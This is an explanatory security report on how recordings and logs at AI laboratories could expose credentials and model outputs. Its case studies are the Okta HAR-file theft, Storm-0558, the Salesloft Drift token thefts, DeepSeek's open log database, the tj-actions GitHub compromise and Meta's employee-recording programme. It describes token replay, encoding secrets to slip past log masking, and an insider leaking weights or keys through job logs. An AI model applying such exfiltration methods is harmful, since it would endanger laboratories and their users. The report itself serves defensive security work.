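Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 model averaged about 6,100 tokens per problem. At roughly four characters per token, 1,000 such examples would fill about 25 megabytes, a sixth of the text needed to print one weight matrix.

An accidental recording would contain a less useful selection. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 examples at random from their collection, the trained model solved only 11 of the 30 AIME problems, though with so few problems, luck could explain some of the difference. Even that random sample came from a collection of hard questions with clean answers, whereas a researcher's ordinary week might contain a few dozen useful answers among hundreds of requests to fix a script. But a thief with a year of recordings from a whole laboratory could do the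 same filtering as the s1 team, which threw away more than 98% of what it had collected.

Failed answers may also be useful to a rival. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the final s1 set to be correct, and the researchers deliberately kept wrong ones to capture the reasoning. They suspect that the open model had already learned to reason during its original training, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated this ability. If so, a small captured set would help a rival that already has a good model much more than one starting from nothing.

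Answers without the reasoning are less reliable as training material. Zhang and colleagues had R1 answer 10,000 questions and trained a small Qwen model on the final answers alone. The model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 71.2% to 61.0%, perhaps because Qwen's developers had already tuned it for that test. Companies that sell reasoning models usually show customers only the answer and a short summary of the reasoning, partly to make copying harder.

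Hiding a model's reasoning protects developers less than they might hope. Zhang and colleagues used another model to write plausible reasoning that fit the answers and summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A small Llama model trained with this reasoning scored 52.4% on MATH500, compared with 16.4% after training on the answers and summaries alone. An internal recording may contain the original reasoning, which would save a thief the work of reconstructing it. But the original can include dead ends that the invented version leaves out, so it is not always better for training.

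These teams deliberately collected answers, mostly from models that anyone could query, and none used a session recording. A recorder built to monitor access to a laboratory's weights might capture few useful answers, since an engineer who copies a checkpoint between servers has no reason to query the model. Evaluation logs and agent transcripts resemble the training sets in these experiments much more closely. If the model is unreleased, they may also be the only place an outsider could find its answers.

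### The 2026 accusations of industrial-scale distillation

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation. The agencies wrote that the companies had made millions of requests since at least late 2024 and taken billions of tokens from models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. That is hundreds of times as much text as 1,000 long reasoning examples. According to the agencies, the companies wanted particular skills, such as software engineering and written-out reasoning, and saved much time and money by copying them.

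China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations were groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. A ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The newspaper added that the agencies had provided no evidence.

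The advisory names models, skills and approximate dates, but some of the dates are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, although the first versions of R1 and V3 came out months before either of them. The agencies may have meant later versions. Whether or not the six companies did what the advisory alleges, the two governments disagree about whether the practice is legitimate, but neither disputes that a model can learn from another model's answers.

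The accusations concern people who queried the models through accounts and resellers, not people who stole recordings. The agencies accordingly advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive, and share information about campaigns that use several providers at once. A thief who takes a year of transcripts from a log store never sends the model a prompt, so the company has no suspicious account to block and cannot alter the answers.

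## Recorded browser sessions stolen from Okta in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, an attacker broke into the customer-support system of Okta, an identity-management company that handles logins for more than 18,000 other companies. Some of the files in the system were recordings that customers' administrators had made of their own browser sessions. The attacker used credentials from these recordings, in one case within half an hour of the recording being uploaded.

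The Okta case is a closer parallel than public notebooks to a system that records access to models, because the files were deliberate recordings of privileged staff at work. But the administrators made them only occasionally, to help fix a fault, and the published accounts do not mention weights or other material from an AI laboratory.

### What a HAR file contains

An HTTP Archive (HAR) file records the requests a browser sends and the replies it receives. Anyone can make one with Chrome's developer tools. Support staff ask for these files so they can replicate what the browser did and find the fault, as Okta (2023) explained in its first advisory on the theft. The lines below are part of an invented entry.

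```json
"request": {
  "method": "GET",
  "headers": [
    {"name": "Cookie", "value": "session=made-up-7b20e9"}
  ],
  "cookies": [
    {"name": "session", "value": "made-up-7b20e9"}
  ]
}
```

The made-up value is a session token. When an administrator logs in, the server checks her password and perhaps a physical security key. It then gives her browser the token, a long random string, so that it doesn't have to repeat those checks for every page. The browser sends the token back with each request, usually in a cookie, and the server treats anyone who sends it as the administrator. A thief who copies the token into another browser can take over her session without her password or security key, until the token expires or someone cancels it.

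A screen video of the same session would probably not contain the token, because browsers do not normally display cookies. A HAR file records the browser's network traffic, so the person who uploads it may never have seen the token, which is the most dangerous part of the file.

### Three weeks in the support system

The intrusion lasted from 28 September to 17 October 2023, according to *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, by Okta's chief security officer (Bradbury, 2023). The thief used a service account (one meant for software, not a person) that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved to that Google account. Okta thinks the thief most likely got them by compromising that account or a personal device belonging to the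 employee.

1Password, which makes a password manager, was the first customer to notice. Computer Weekly reported that one of its IT staff had made a HAR file at an Okta support agent's request. Early on 29 September, the thief used the session from that recording to reach 1Password's Okta administration pages, according to Help Net Security's *1Password also affected by Okta Support System breach*. The thief then requested a list of administrators, and the employee received an unexpected email about it, according to the Hong Kong security centre HKCERT. Canahuati (2023) wrote in *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* that 1Password stopped the activity at once and found that the thief had not reached any user data.

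Nobody yet knew where the token had come from. 1Password at first suspected hotel Wi-Fi the employee had used, while Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password.

On 2 October, an administrator at the security company BeyondTrust uploaded a HAR file, also at Okta's request. BeyondTrust (2023) reported that within 30 minutes, someone was using the file's session cookie from an IP address in Malaysia. The administrator had logged in with FIDO2, which resists phishing, but the cookie came from a session that had already passed that check. BeyondTrust allowed access to the administration console only from devices it managed, so the thief could not open it. The thief switched to Okta's API, where that rule did not apply, and created an account named "svc_network_backup" to resemble a real service account. BeyondTrust's monitoring detected this, and its staff disabled the account before anyone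 could use it.

HAR files were rare at BeyondTrust, so the recent upload stood out when the company's investigators looked for a cause. They told Okta on 2 October that they suspected it had been breached, and the next day asked it to escalate the matter to its security team. Okta did not confirm the breach to them until 19 October.

Part of the delay came from how Okta searched its logs. The system recorded one type of event when a user opened a file through a support case, and another type with a different ID when a user opened it through the general Files tab, as the thief did. Okta's investigators concentrated on the support cases and missed the downloads for 14 days. This probably also explains an early dispute with 1Password, since Okta's logs seemed to show that nobody had opened the employee's file until after the attack. On 13 October, BeyondTrust supplied an IP address that the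 thief had used. Okta searched for it, found the service account on 16 October and disabled it the next day.

The attacks continued on 18 October, when someone used a token from a support ticket to enter the Okta system of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and compromised two employees' accounts there. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reports that Cloudflare's staff detected the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta warned them. They contained it before the attacker reached customers' data.

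Zaman and colleagues took the attack as a sign that the thief was still in Okta's support system on 18 October. Okta's timeline suggests another explanation. On 17 October, Okta cancelled the tokens in every file it knew the thief had opened, but its logs were missing the thief's last few hours of activity. It found more stolen files on 19 October and cancelled their tokens too. If Cloudflare's recording was among those files, the thief had lost access to the support system by 18 October but still had a working token from the recording.

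In its final count, Okta found that the thief had accessed files belonging to 134 customers and hijacked the sessions of five. Not all of the files were HAR files. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2023), Okta had told journalists in October that it had notified about 170 customers, and it added in late November that the thief had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users. That loss affected far more people but was much less dangerous, since names and email addresses alone do not give access to an account.

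Okta blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops and added monitoring to the support system. It also released a feature that makes administrators log in again when their network changes. When Okta announced the feature, customers had to turn it on themselves.

### Microsoft's missing crash dump

Okta's customers recorded browser sessions protected by strong logins, then sent the recordings to a system that a thief could enter with one saved password. The recordings contained tokens that still worked when they arrived. In September 2023, Microsoft proposed that one of its most valuable keys had leaked in a similar way, but it has not found the file that would prove this.

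In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group, which the Board links to China, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Unlike a stolen session token, which opens one user's session, a signing key can create new tokens for any number of users. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let its tokens open organisations' mailboxes too.

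Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how Storm-0558 could have obtained the key. A signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that engineers use to diagnose failures. The software should have removed the key from the dump, but a timing error left it in. Staff then moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging system on the company's internet-connected network, and scans for credentials missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who could reach that system. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft, but called this the most probable route.

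In March 2024, Microsoft added a correction above the post, saying it had found no crash dump that contained the key. It also withdrew its statement that moving such dumps was standard practice, and said only that its rules had not forbidden it.

| Claim | Position in March 2024 |
|---|---|
| Storm-0558 had the 2016 key and forged tokens with it | Established |
| Storm-0558 used an engineer's account to enter Microsoft's network in 2021 | Reported by Microsoft, with no direct evidence of a link to the 2023 theft |
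| Staff could move crash dumps out of the isolated network | Possible at the time, and now against Microsoft's rules |
| A crash dump contained the key | Microsoft found no such dump |
| Storm-0558 took the key from the debugging system | A hypothesis, with no logs to confirm it |

Microsoft realised soon after publishing the post that it was inaccurate. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November 2023, but corrected the post only after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft's teams had drawn up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and were still investigating them nine months after discovering the break-in. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group got the key.

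Microsoft still favours a broader version of its original hypothesis, in which unspecified "operational errors" let the key out and the group found it in the debugging system. That may be right, but a leak through a diagnostic file has not been proven. The evidence shows only that Microsoft, which knew its own systems best, considered this route plausible and could not rule it out.

### Support cases searched for keys in 2025

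In August 2025, thieves went through support records on a much larger scale. They started with Drift, a Salesloft chatbot that many businesses had connected to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Each connection relied on an OAuth token, which lets one program use another without a person logging in. The thieves stole these tokens and exported data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between about 8 and 18 August. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google report that the thieves then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the data company Snowflake, and judge that their main aim was to collect credentials. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that the thieves targeted more than 700 Drift customers.

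Cloudflare was again among the victims and published a detailed timeline (Cloudflare, 2025). The thieves first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning how much data it held and how fast they could export it. On 17 August, they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare learned of the problem only when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, and it reconstructed the theft from other logs.

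Cloudflare does not ask customers to put secrets in support cases, but some had pasted in keys or logs. Its staff found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no suspicious activity linked to any of them. They were searching for Cloudflare's own secrets, so the count excludes other credentials that customers may have pasted, such as Amazon keys.

These support cases are less like session recordings than HAR files are, because people typed most of the text themselves and the thieves did not get any attachments. But a log pasted into a case is part of a recording, and the thieves evidently expected to find some. On 9 August, they had used TruffleHog, a free secrets scanner that defenders also use, to test a Cloudflare token from an unknown source, which was invalid.

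### Cleaning files before upload

Okta advises customers to remove credentials, cookies and session tokens from a HAR file before sharing it. Doing this by hand is unreliable because the browser sends the same cookie with many requests, so the file can contain dozens of copies. Software can remove every copy from the expected fields, but a token may also appear in a URL or a server's response, and automatic redaction misses some secrets.

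If the fault concerns the login itself, support staff may need to know whether the token changed between requests. A cleaning tool can replace each distinct token with a different label, so staff can see the change but can't use the token.

The company that receives the file could clean it on arrival, which would protect customers who forget to. But the original would still pass through the company's systems, and a company can trust its own filters too much. Microsoft designed its crash dumps to leave out sensitive data and also scanned them for credentials, but it acknowledged in its 2024 correction that its investigations had found limitations in the scanning.

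As a simple precaution, an administrator can log out after saving the recording and before uploading it. If the service cancels the session token at logout, the token in the file will no longer work. This takes a minute, but it does not cancel any API key in the recording.

### Shortening the life of a credential

The thief used BeyondTrust's cookie within 30 minutes, so even a one-hour limit would not have stopped that attack. But the thief reached the files of 134 customers and hijacked the sessions of only five. Expired tokens may be one reason for the difference, which Okta has not explained.

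A mistake that exposes a long-lived credential can cause harm years later. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 signing key in March 2021 but delayed it, then stopped replacing such keys after a manual replacement caused a major outage. If Microsoft had replaced its keys regularly, the stolen key would have been useless by 2023. The Board recommends replacing keys automatically, for instance every month, which would also avoid the manual process that caused the outage.

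Companies also leave unused credentials active. The security company Zscaler stopped using Drift in July 2025 but kept its token active, planning to retire it by the end of August once it was sure that nothing still used it. Before then, the thieves used the token to take customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. Zscaler cancelled the token as soon as Salesforce alerted it, a week after the thefts had ended.

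### Tying a token to a network or device

Okta was also a Drift customer, and the thieves tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. The attempt failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits the same approach with protecting the company when thieves stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, that October. Okta sells products that restrict tokens, so it has a reason to promote this approach, but the contrast with Zscaler is good evidence that it works.

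Network restrictions suit programs better than people, because programs usually connect from a small range of addresses, while people travel and work from home. Bradbury told CyberScoop that testing the restrictions can take days or weeks, and many online services do not offer them at all.

A stricter method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties an OAuth token to the program that requested it. The program creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key and sends the public key with its token request, and the server links the token to that public key. Each time the program uses the token, it must use the private key to sign a short statement of what it is requesting and when. A recording of the traffic would contain the token and some old signatures, but not the private key, so a thief could not sign a new request.

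DPoP would have made the stolen Drift tokens useless on another machine if Salesforce and Drift had both used it. It covers OAuth tokens, so it would not by itself have protected the browser cookies in Okta's HAR files. It also does not stop a thief who has a signing key from issuing a new token tied to their own machine. The Board recommends that services guard against forged tokens by keeping a list of every token they issue and rejecting any not on it.

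These restrictions have to cover every way into a system. BeyondTrust had limited its console to managed devices, but the thief used the API instead.

For an AI laboratory, tying tokens to a device is probably the best protection against replay, because it works even when someone forgets to clean a file. But it protects only the credential. If a researcher records a fault in an internal chat tool, the HAR file can also contain the unreleased model's answers, which a thief can read without logging in. Where possible, the researcher should reproduce the fault in a test account with invented prompts and a public model, and send that recording instead.

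## Two leaks through logs in 2025: DeepSeek and GitHub build logs

Okta's customers had to make and upload each browser recording by hand, but servers and automated jobs write most logs all day, whether or not anyone plans to read them. In January 2025, security researchers found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a log database open to the internet. Two months later, an attacker tampered with a component that thousands of software projects used, and some of those projects' credentials appeared in logs that anyone with a GitHub account could read.

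An AI laboratory such as DeepSeek might keep session recordings in the kind of log database that leaked, but the published findings describe logs from DeepSeek's chat service, not from staff working with weights. The GitHub logs came from ordinary software projects. They are still a useful parallel for unattended research jobs, since few public sources describe the logs of AI laboratories' own training clusters.

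### What DeepSeek's log database held

Engineers who run an online service need to search its logs quickly, for instance to count how many requests failed in the last hour. DeepSeek used ClickHouse, an open-source database first developed by the Russian company Yandex. Wiz, whose researchers found the open database, notes that ClickHouse is often used to store logs. It stores each column of a table separately, so a query about times and error codes reads only those two columns and is fast even on a very large table. A thief can use the same speed to search a million lines for keys without copying the whole table first.

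One table, called "log_stream", contained more than a million entries. Wiz described five of its columns.

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Times, starting on 6 January 2025 |
| span_name | References to DeepSeek's internal API endpoints, the addresses where its programs take requests |
| string.values | The log text, including chats, API keys and details of the servers |
| _service | The DeepSeek service that wrote the entry |
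| _source | The origin of the request, with more chats, keys and folder structures |

The chats and keys were in plain text. Wiz does not explain how the keys got into the logs. Keys often end up in logs because a program records each incoming request in full for debugging, which saves both the user's message and the key sent with it. The browser recordings in the Okta case contained session tokens for much the same reason.

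### How Wiz found the database

Wiz researcher Gal Nagli began by listing DeepSeek's public web addresses, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a 'rookie' cyber error*. He found about 30, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot and a status page. He then checked which ports, the numbered channels on which a server accepts connections, were open at these addresses. Websites normally use two standard ports, but two of DeepSeek's addresses also accepted connections on others, and those ports led to ClickHouse.

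The database had a web page for running queries that required no password. One short command listed the tables. Wiz says it found the database within minutes of starting its search.

Wiz did not know whom to contact, so it sent the details to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find, as Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* reports. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, said it took less than an hour in Reuters' *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, cyber firm says*, while CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* says "within hours". DeepSeek did not comment to either outlet, so there is no timing from the company. All three accounts agree that it acted the same day.

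### What Wiz saw and what it inferred

Wiz saw the list of tables and the kinds of data in the log. It says it only listed what was there and ran no intrusive queries, but it must have looked at some entries, because it told Silicon UK that the prompts it viewed were in Chinese. It also reports that an outsider had full control over the database, which would normally include changing or deleting entries, though Wiz does not describe trying either. If a laboratory kept its session recordings in a database like this, an intruder could steal them and then delete the record of the visit.

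Wiz also warned that an attacker could have used ClickHouse's function for reading local files to take passwords and other files from the server. It suggested that an attacker could have moved further into DeepSeek's systems as well. Both risks depended on how DeepSeek had configured the database, which Wiz did not test.

The damage is hard to judge from the published accounts. Wiz does not say whether any of the keys worked, how many people's chats it found or how long the database had been open. The first entry dates from 6 January, but DeepSeek could have opened the database to the internet before or after that. The count of a million entries does not show how many chats were exposed, since one message can produce many log lines. Wiz does not mention weights, training code or research notes.

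Luttwak believed that Wiz was probably not the first to find the database, because it was so easy to find. This is a reasonable guess, since many people scan the internet for open databases, but nobody has publicly shown that anyone else read the data. DeepSeek's connection records might show whether anyone else did, if the company kept them where an intruder could not alter them. DeepSeek said the same week that "large-scale malicious attacks" were disrupting new registrations, but none of the reports link those attacks to the database.

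Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, report that South Korea's privacy regulator found security flaws at DeepSeek, including in access controls around development environments, and that the company fixed them during the inspection. The regulator may have found the same weakness as Wiz, since one of the two addresses Wiz found began with "dev", a common label for development systems. But Christakis and Raj do not mention the database in that passage, so the regulator may have meant something else.

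A password or firewall rule would have kept Wiz out, but disk encryption would not have, because a running database returns decrypted data to any client with access.

### What a build log is and who can read it

Software projects on GitHub often use GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs automatically. For example, when a developer submits a change, a job might test the new code and then publish it. GitHub saves the text that the job prints as a build log, so that developers can find out why a job failed.

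GitHub gives the job the credentials it needs, such as a key for uploading the finished program. These should not appear in the log, and GitHub hides exact copies of any secret the project has registered.

Anyone who can read a project can also view, search and download its logs, according to GitHub's *Using workflow run logs*. For a public project, that means anyone logged in to GitHub. Only people with permission to change the project can delete a log. Unless someone deletes it, GitHub keeps the log for 90 days by default, according to Tufts' *Artifact and Github Actions Log Retention*.

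Public logs let volunteers on open-source projects see why a change failed a test and fix the problem without asking the project's owners for help. The logs are safe only as long as no job prints anything secret.

### How a tampered component put secrets in the logs

Developers build many of these jobs from components written by other people. One such component, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files a developer has changed, so a job can skip tests for the rest. More than 23,000 projects used it, according to *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025), the account by StepSecurity, the company that discovered the attack.

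The attacker reached this component through several others. In *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, Gil, Hahami and colleagues trace the attack back to SpotBugs, a tool for finding faults in code, in November 2024. From there, the attacker got into reviewdog, a group of code-review tools. The tj-actions project ran a reviewdog component in its own jobs, and the altered version exposed an access token that could be used to change tj-actions' code. Gil and colleagues found that the attacker had first targeted agentkit, a toolkit for AI agents from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, but was unable to use Coinbase's secrets.

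On 14 March 2025, the attacker used the stolen token to add malicious code to tj-actions/changed-files. A project usually selects a component by a version label, and whoever controls the component can move that label to different code. The attacker moved all 361 of the component's labels to this code (Esler, 2025, *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*). A project that had used the same version for years therefore ran the malicious code the next time one of its jobs started, even though nobody on the project had changed anything.

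The malicious code collected credentials from the memory of the machine running the job, encoded them and printed them in the log. Because of the encoding, GitHub's filter for exact copies did not detect them.

StepSecurity noticed the attack when its software, which monitors the network connections that jobs make, detected the component contacting an unexpected address. GitHub removed the component on 15 March, almost a day after the attack began, and restored a clean version eight hours later. Sharma found no evidence that the code had sent the secrets anywhere other than the logs, so the attacker, or anyone else who wanted them, had to read them there.

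### How many projects leaked secrets

Far fewer projects leaked secrets than used the component. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* gives figures from the security company Endor Labs, which examined the period of the attack.

| Group | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| Used the component, according to StepSecurity | More than 23,000 |
| Referred to it during the attack, according to Endor Labs | 5,416 |
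| Ran it during the attack | 614 |
| Leaked secrets into their logs | 218 |

Some of the 614 projects escaped because they had run the component before the attacker moved all the labels. Others had selected it by its commit hash, a long identifier calculated from its contents. Nobody can point an existing hash at different code, so those projects kept running the original version.

GitGuardian separately found signs of the attack in 276 job runs, which had exposed 603 secrets. Of these, 466 (77%) were temporary tokens that GitHub creates for a single job and that expire when the job ends, or after 24 hours at most. The rest included keys for Amazon's cloud and for DockerHub, which distributes software. By the time GitGuardian tested the secrets, it could confirm only about six (1%) as valid.

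Both counts are probably too low. GitGuardian found that the logs of 256 runs were already gone, so outsiders cannot check what they contained. Outsiders also cannot see the logs of private projects, where the same code would have exposed the secrets to every colleague with read access.

Short-lived tokens did much to limit the damage. An attacker who relies on logs has to find the right ones among thousands of projects and read them before the tokens expire. GitGuardian considered this a poor way to steal temporary tokens at scale, so it thought the attacker may have wanted only one particular project. According to StepSecurity, attackers in a later campaign called GhostAction avoided the delay by altering jobs so that they sent 3,325 secrets directly to a server the attackers controlled.

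### The advice from CISA and GitHub

CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) reported that the flaw was fixed in version 46.0.1. The agency urged users to apply the recommended fixes and be more careful with all third-party components. It also added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

In an advisory reproduced in the vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), GitHub told users to check every job that ran on 14 or 15 March and to cancel and replace any secrets they found in the logs. A GitHub spokesperson told SecurityWeek, in *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed*, that there was no evidence that GitHub itself had been breached, and that users should always review a component before updating to a new version. Reviewing updates is sensible in general, but it would not have stopped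 this attack, which reached projects that had not updated anything.

To deal with that problem, GitHub has more recently advised projects to select third-party components by their full commit hash. Only 30% of the code changes in GitGuardian's sample had done so. However, a project that stays on one exact version misses security fixes until somebody updates the hash. Pinning can also fail if the chosen component loads another one by a movable label.

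GitHub also recommends replacing stored secrets with identity tokens. A job uses its token to prove which project it belongs to, and the outside service decides what the job may do. The project then has no permanent key that a tampered component could print to the log.

The order of the clean-up matters too. GitGuardian advised owners to delete their logs immediately and consider replacing their keys, while Sharma put reading the logs and replacing the secrets first. Sharma's order is better for a private project, because an owner who deletes a log unread can't tell which secrets it exposed and has to replace every secret it might have exposed. In a public project, strangers can download the log until it is deleted, so the owner should save a private copy, delete the public one and then replace the secrets.

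### Why the two leaks need different fixes

DeepSeek presumably never meant outsiders to read its logs, but they could because the database required no authentication. On GitHub, the access rules worked as intended. Strangers were allowed to read the build logs, and the attacker caused secrets to be written to them.

A password on DeepSeek's database would have fixed its problem, even with all the keys still inside. A public GitHub project can't protect its logs this way because they are meant to be public, so it has to keep secrets out of them or make sure the secrets expire quickly. Those measures would not have protected DeepSeek's users, because their chats were themselves sensitive and could not expire.

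A laboratory's job logs can leak in both ways. Staff usually share them widely inside the company, much as a public project shares its logs with everyone, and the laboratory keeps them in a central store that somebody can misconfigure.

### Logs from queued research jobs

The 2026 draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive work near the weights, but researchers could still submit jobs to a queue. The job log would save whatever those jobs printed. If the researcher in the invented session submitted a script that printed her 64 numbers, she could read them in the log that afternoon.

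Suppose a researcher submits an overnight training run. The job prints its settings at the start, then ten sample answers every thousand steps so that she can see whether the model is improving. During the night it loses its connection to storage and crashes, and the error report includes the access key. By morning, one text file contains the training settings, dozens of answers from an unreleased model and a working access key. If the scheduler saves logs in a shared folder, the whole team can read the file. The researcher did nothing unusual and never had interactive access to the machine.

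A dishonest employee could also leak data on purpose by printing it to the logs. Encoded compactly as text, the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up about 19 gigabytes. If the laboratory limited each log to 10 megabytes, copying the model would take about 1,900 jobs, which someone should notice. A size limit is therefore worth having, but one that allows useful logs will also let through small items such as a steering vector or an access key.

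Reviewing each script before it runs would catch an obvious attempt to print the weights, but it would miss a tampered library because the script that loads it looks unchanged. The GitHub projects had this problem, since their own instructions were harmless. The draft standard's requirement for signed code helps here only if the signature covers every library the job loads as well as the researcher's script.

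The laboratory also has to decide who can read the logs. On GitHub, anyone who can read the code can read the log. That works for a project whose jobs handle nothing more sensitive than the code, but it is a bad rule for a research job. Five hundred engineers might reasonably have access to an evaluation script, while only fifty may work with the checkpoint it loads. Because the log can contain the checkpoint's answers, the laboratory should let only those fifty read it.

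That makes repairs slower, because the engineer on call may be among the other 450 and unable to see why a job failed. The laboratory could put routine measurements, such as memory use and running time, in a store that every engineer can read, and keep the printed text in a restricted one. Error messages are harder to place, because the engineer needs them but keys and file paths tend to appear in them. Temporary access to a single log, with a second person's approval, is probably the best compromise.

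The restricted store needs a login and a network address that outsiders cannot reach. A laboratory can check this by scanning its own systems the way Nagli scanned DeepSeek's, covering every port and not just the standard ones. The scan takes little enough effort to repeat every day. It finds only stores open to the internet, so someone should also try to open the log store from an ordinary employee's account.

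## Meta's recordings of employees' computers, 2026

In June 2026, employees of Meta, which develops AI models, learned that anyone in the company could read data from recordings of their work computers. No outsider had broken in. A test from an ordinary employee's account could have revealed the problem earlier.

Meta's recordings are closer to a laboratory's session recordings than anything in the Okta, DeepSeek or GitHub cases, because they captured keystrokes, clicks and some screen content from people working at an AI company. But Meta wanted its researchers to train models on the recordings, whereas security recordings are meant for a few investigators checking what staff did. None of the reports mentions a leak of weights.

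### What Meta set out to record

In April 2026, Meta told staff it was installing software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on the computers of its US-based employees. The software would run on work-related apps and websites, record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional snapshots of the screen, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026).

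Meta wanted to build agents that could do office work. Its internal announcement, quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), said AI models were good at research and coding but still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told employees that models learn from watching "really smart people do things", and that Meta's staff were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data.

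Most US staff had to take part, and at first nobody could opt out. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026) quotes the company as promising not to use it for "any other purpose" than training. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told worried employees that the programme was "tightly controlled" and had the same storage systems and access controls as Meta's other sensitive data. The security of the recordings therefore depended on access rules that somebody could set wrongly.

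More than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the programme by the end of May. They warned that collecting the data created security and regulatory risks, including "the potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure". The petition later reached nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Turner's *Meta Pauses AI Training Scheme Over Employee Data Access*.

### What Reuters found in May

On 29 May, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that the programme collected more than Meta had first described. Some of their evidence came from Meta's documents and some from an employee who had analysed MCI's log files with the help of Anthropic's Claude.

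| What MCI did | Source of the claim | Meta's position |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screen content | Meta's memos | Announced in April |
| Collected data from more than 200 apps and websites | A list Meta gave to staff | Confirmed the approximate number |
| Captured messages from colleagues abroad to US staff | Meta's question-and-answer document | Confirmed |
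| Recorded copied text, code changes, web addresses and when computers slept | The employee's analysis | Called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" |
| Stored these details unencrypted | The employee's analysis | Same response |

Other employees repeated the analysis and got the same results, so the claim about unencrypted storage has fairly good support, but Meta has not confirmed it. Meta did not say which conclusions were wrong, and the employee's post later disappeared from the company's internal forum. It is unclear whether the unencrypted files were on the laptops or on Meta's servers.

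If the analysis is right, the copied text may have been the most dangerous part. People often copy and paste keys from a password manager, so a recorder that saves the clipboard would capture keys that one saving only keystrokes would miss.

The analysis also found that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data-security software, which gave MCI access to these extra details, and that Meta then stored them less securely than the security software did. This is the strongest link between Meta's programme and a laboratory's security recorder, because a company that already monitors its computers for theft can collect training data with little extra work.

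### Why a pause button misses secrets

Meta loosened its recording rules on 2 June. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in its AI division, said in a memo that employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026). Kasriel wrote that Meta remained confident in its privacy protections but had heard employees' concerns about personal data, battery life and control over the recording, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*.

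Bosworth later gave a different reason in an interview described in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. He said the programme was collecting too many examples of the same actions, and that variety mattered much more for a model than volume, so Meta could let people leave. He also spoke of an "infinite pause", which does not match the 30-minute limit in the memo, so Meta may have relaxed the limit later in June.

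A worker can pause the recording in time only if they know what is about to appear, such as when they plan to fill in a tax form. The researcher in the invented session did not expect her configuration to include an access key. By the time she saw it, a recorder like Meta's would already have saved it. The same could happen with a pop-up message or an error report that contained a file path.

If an employee in Dublin sends a confidential message to a colleague in California, the software on the colleague's computer can record the message. The colleague can pause the software, but the sender cannot and may not know whether it is running.

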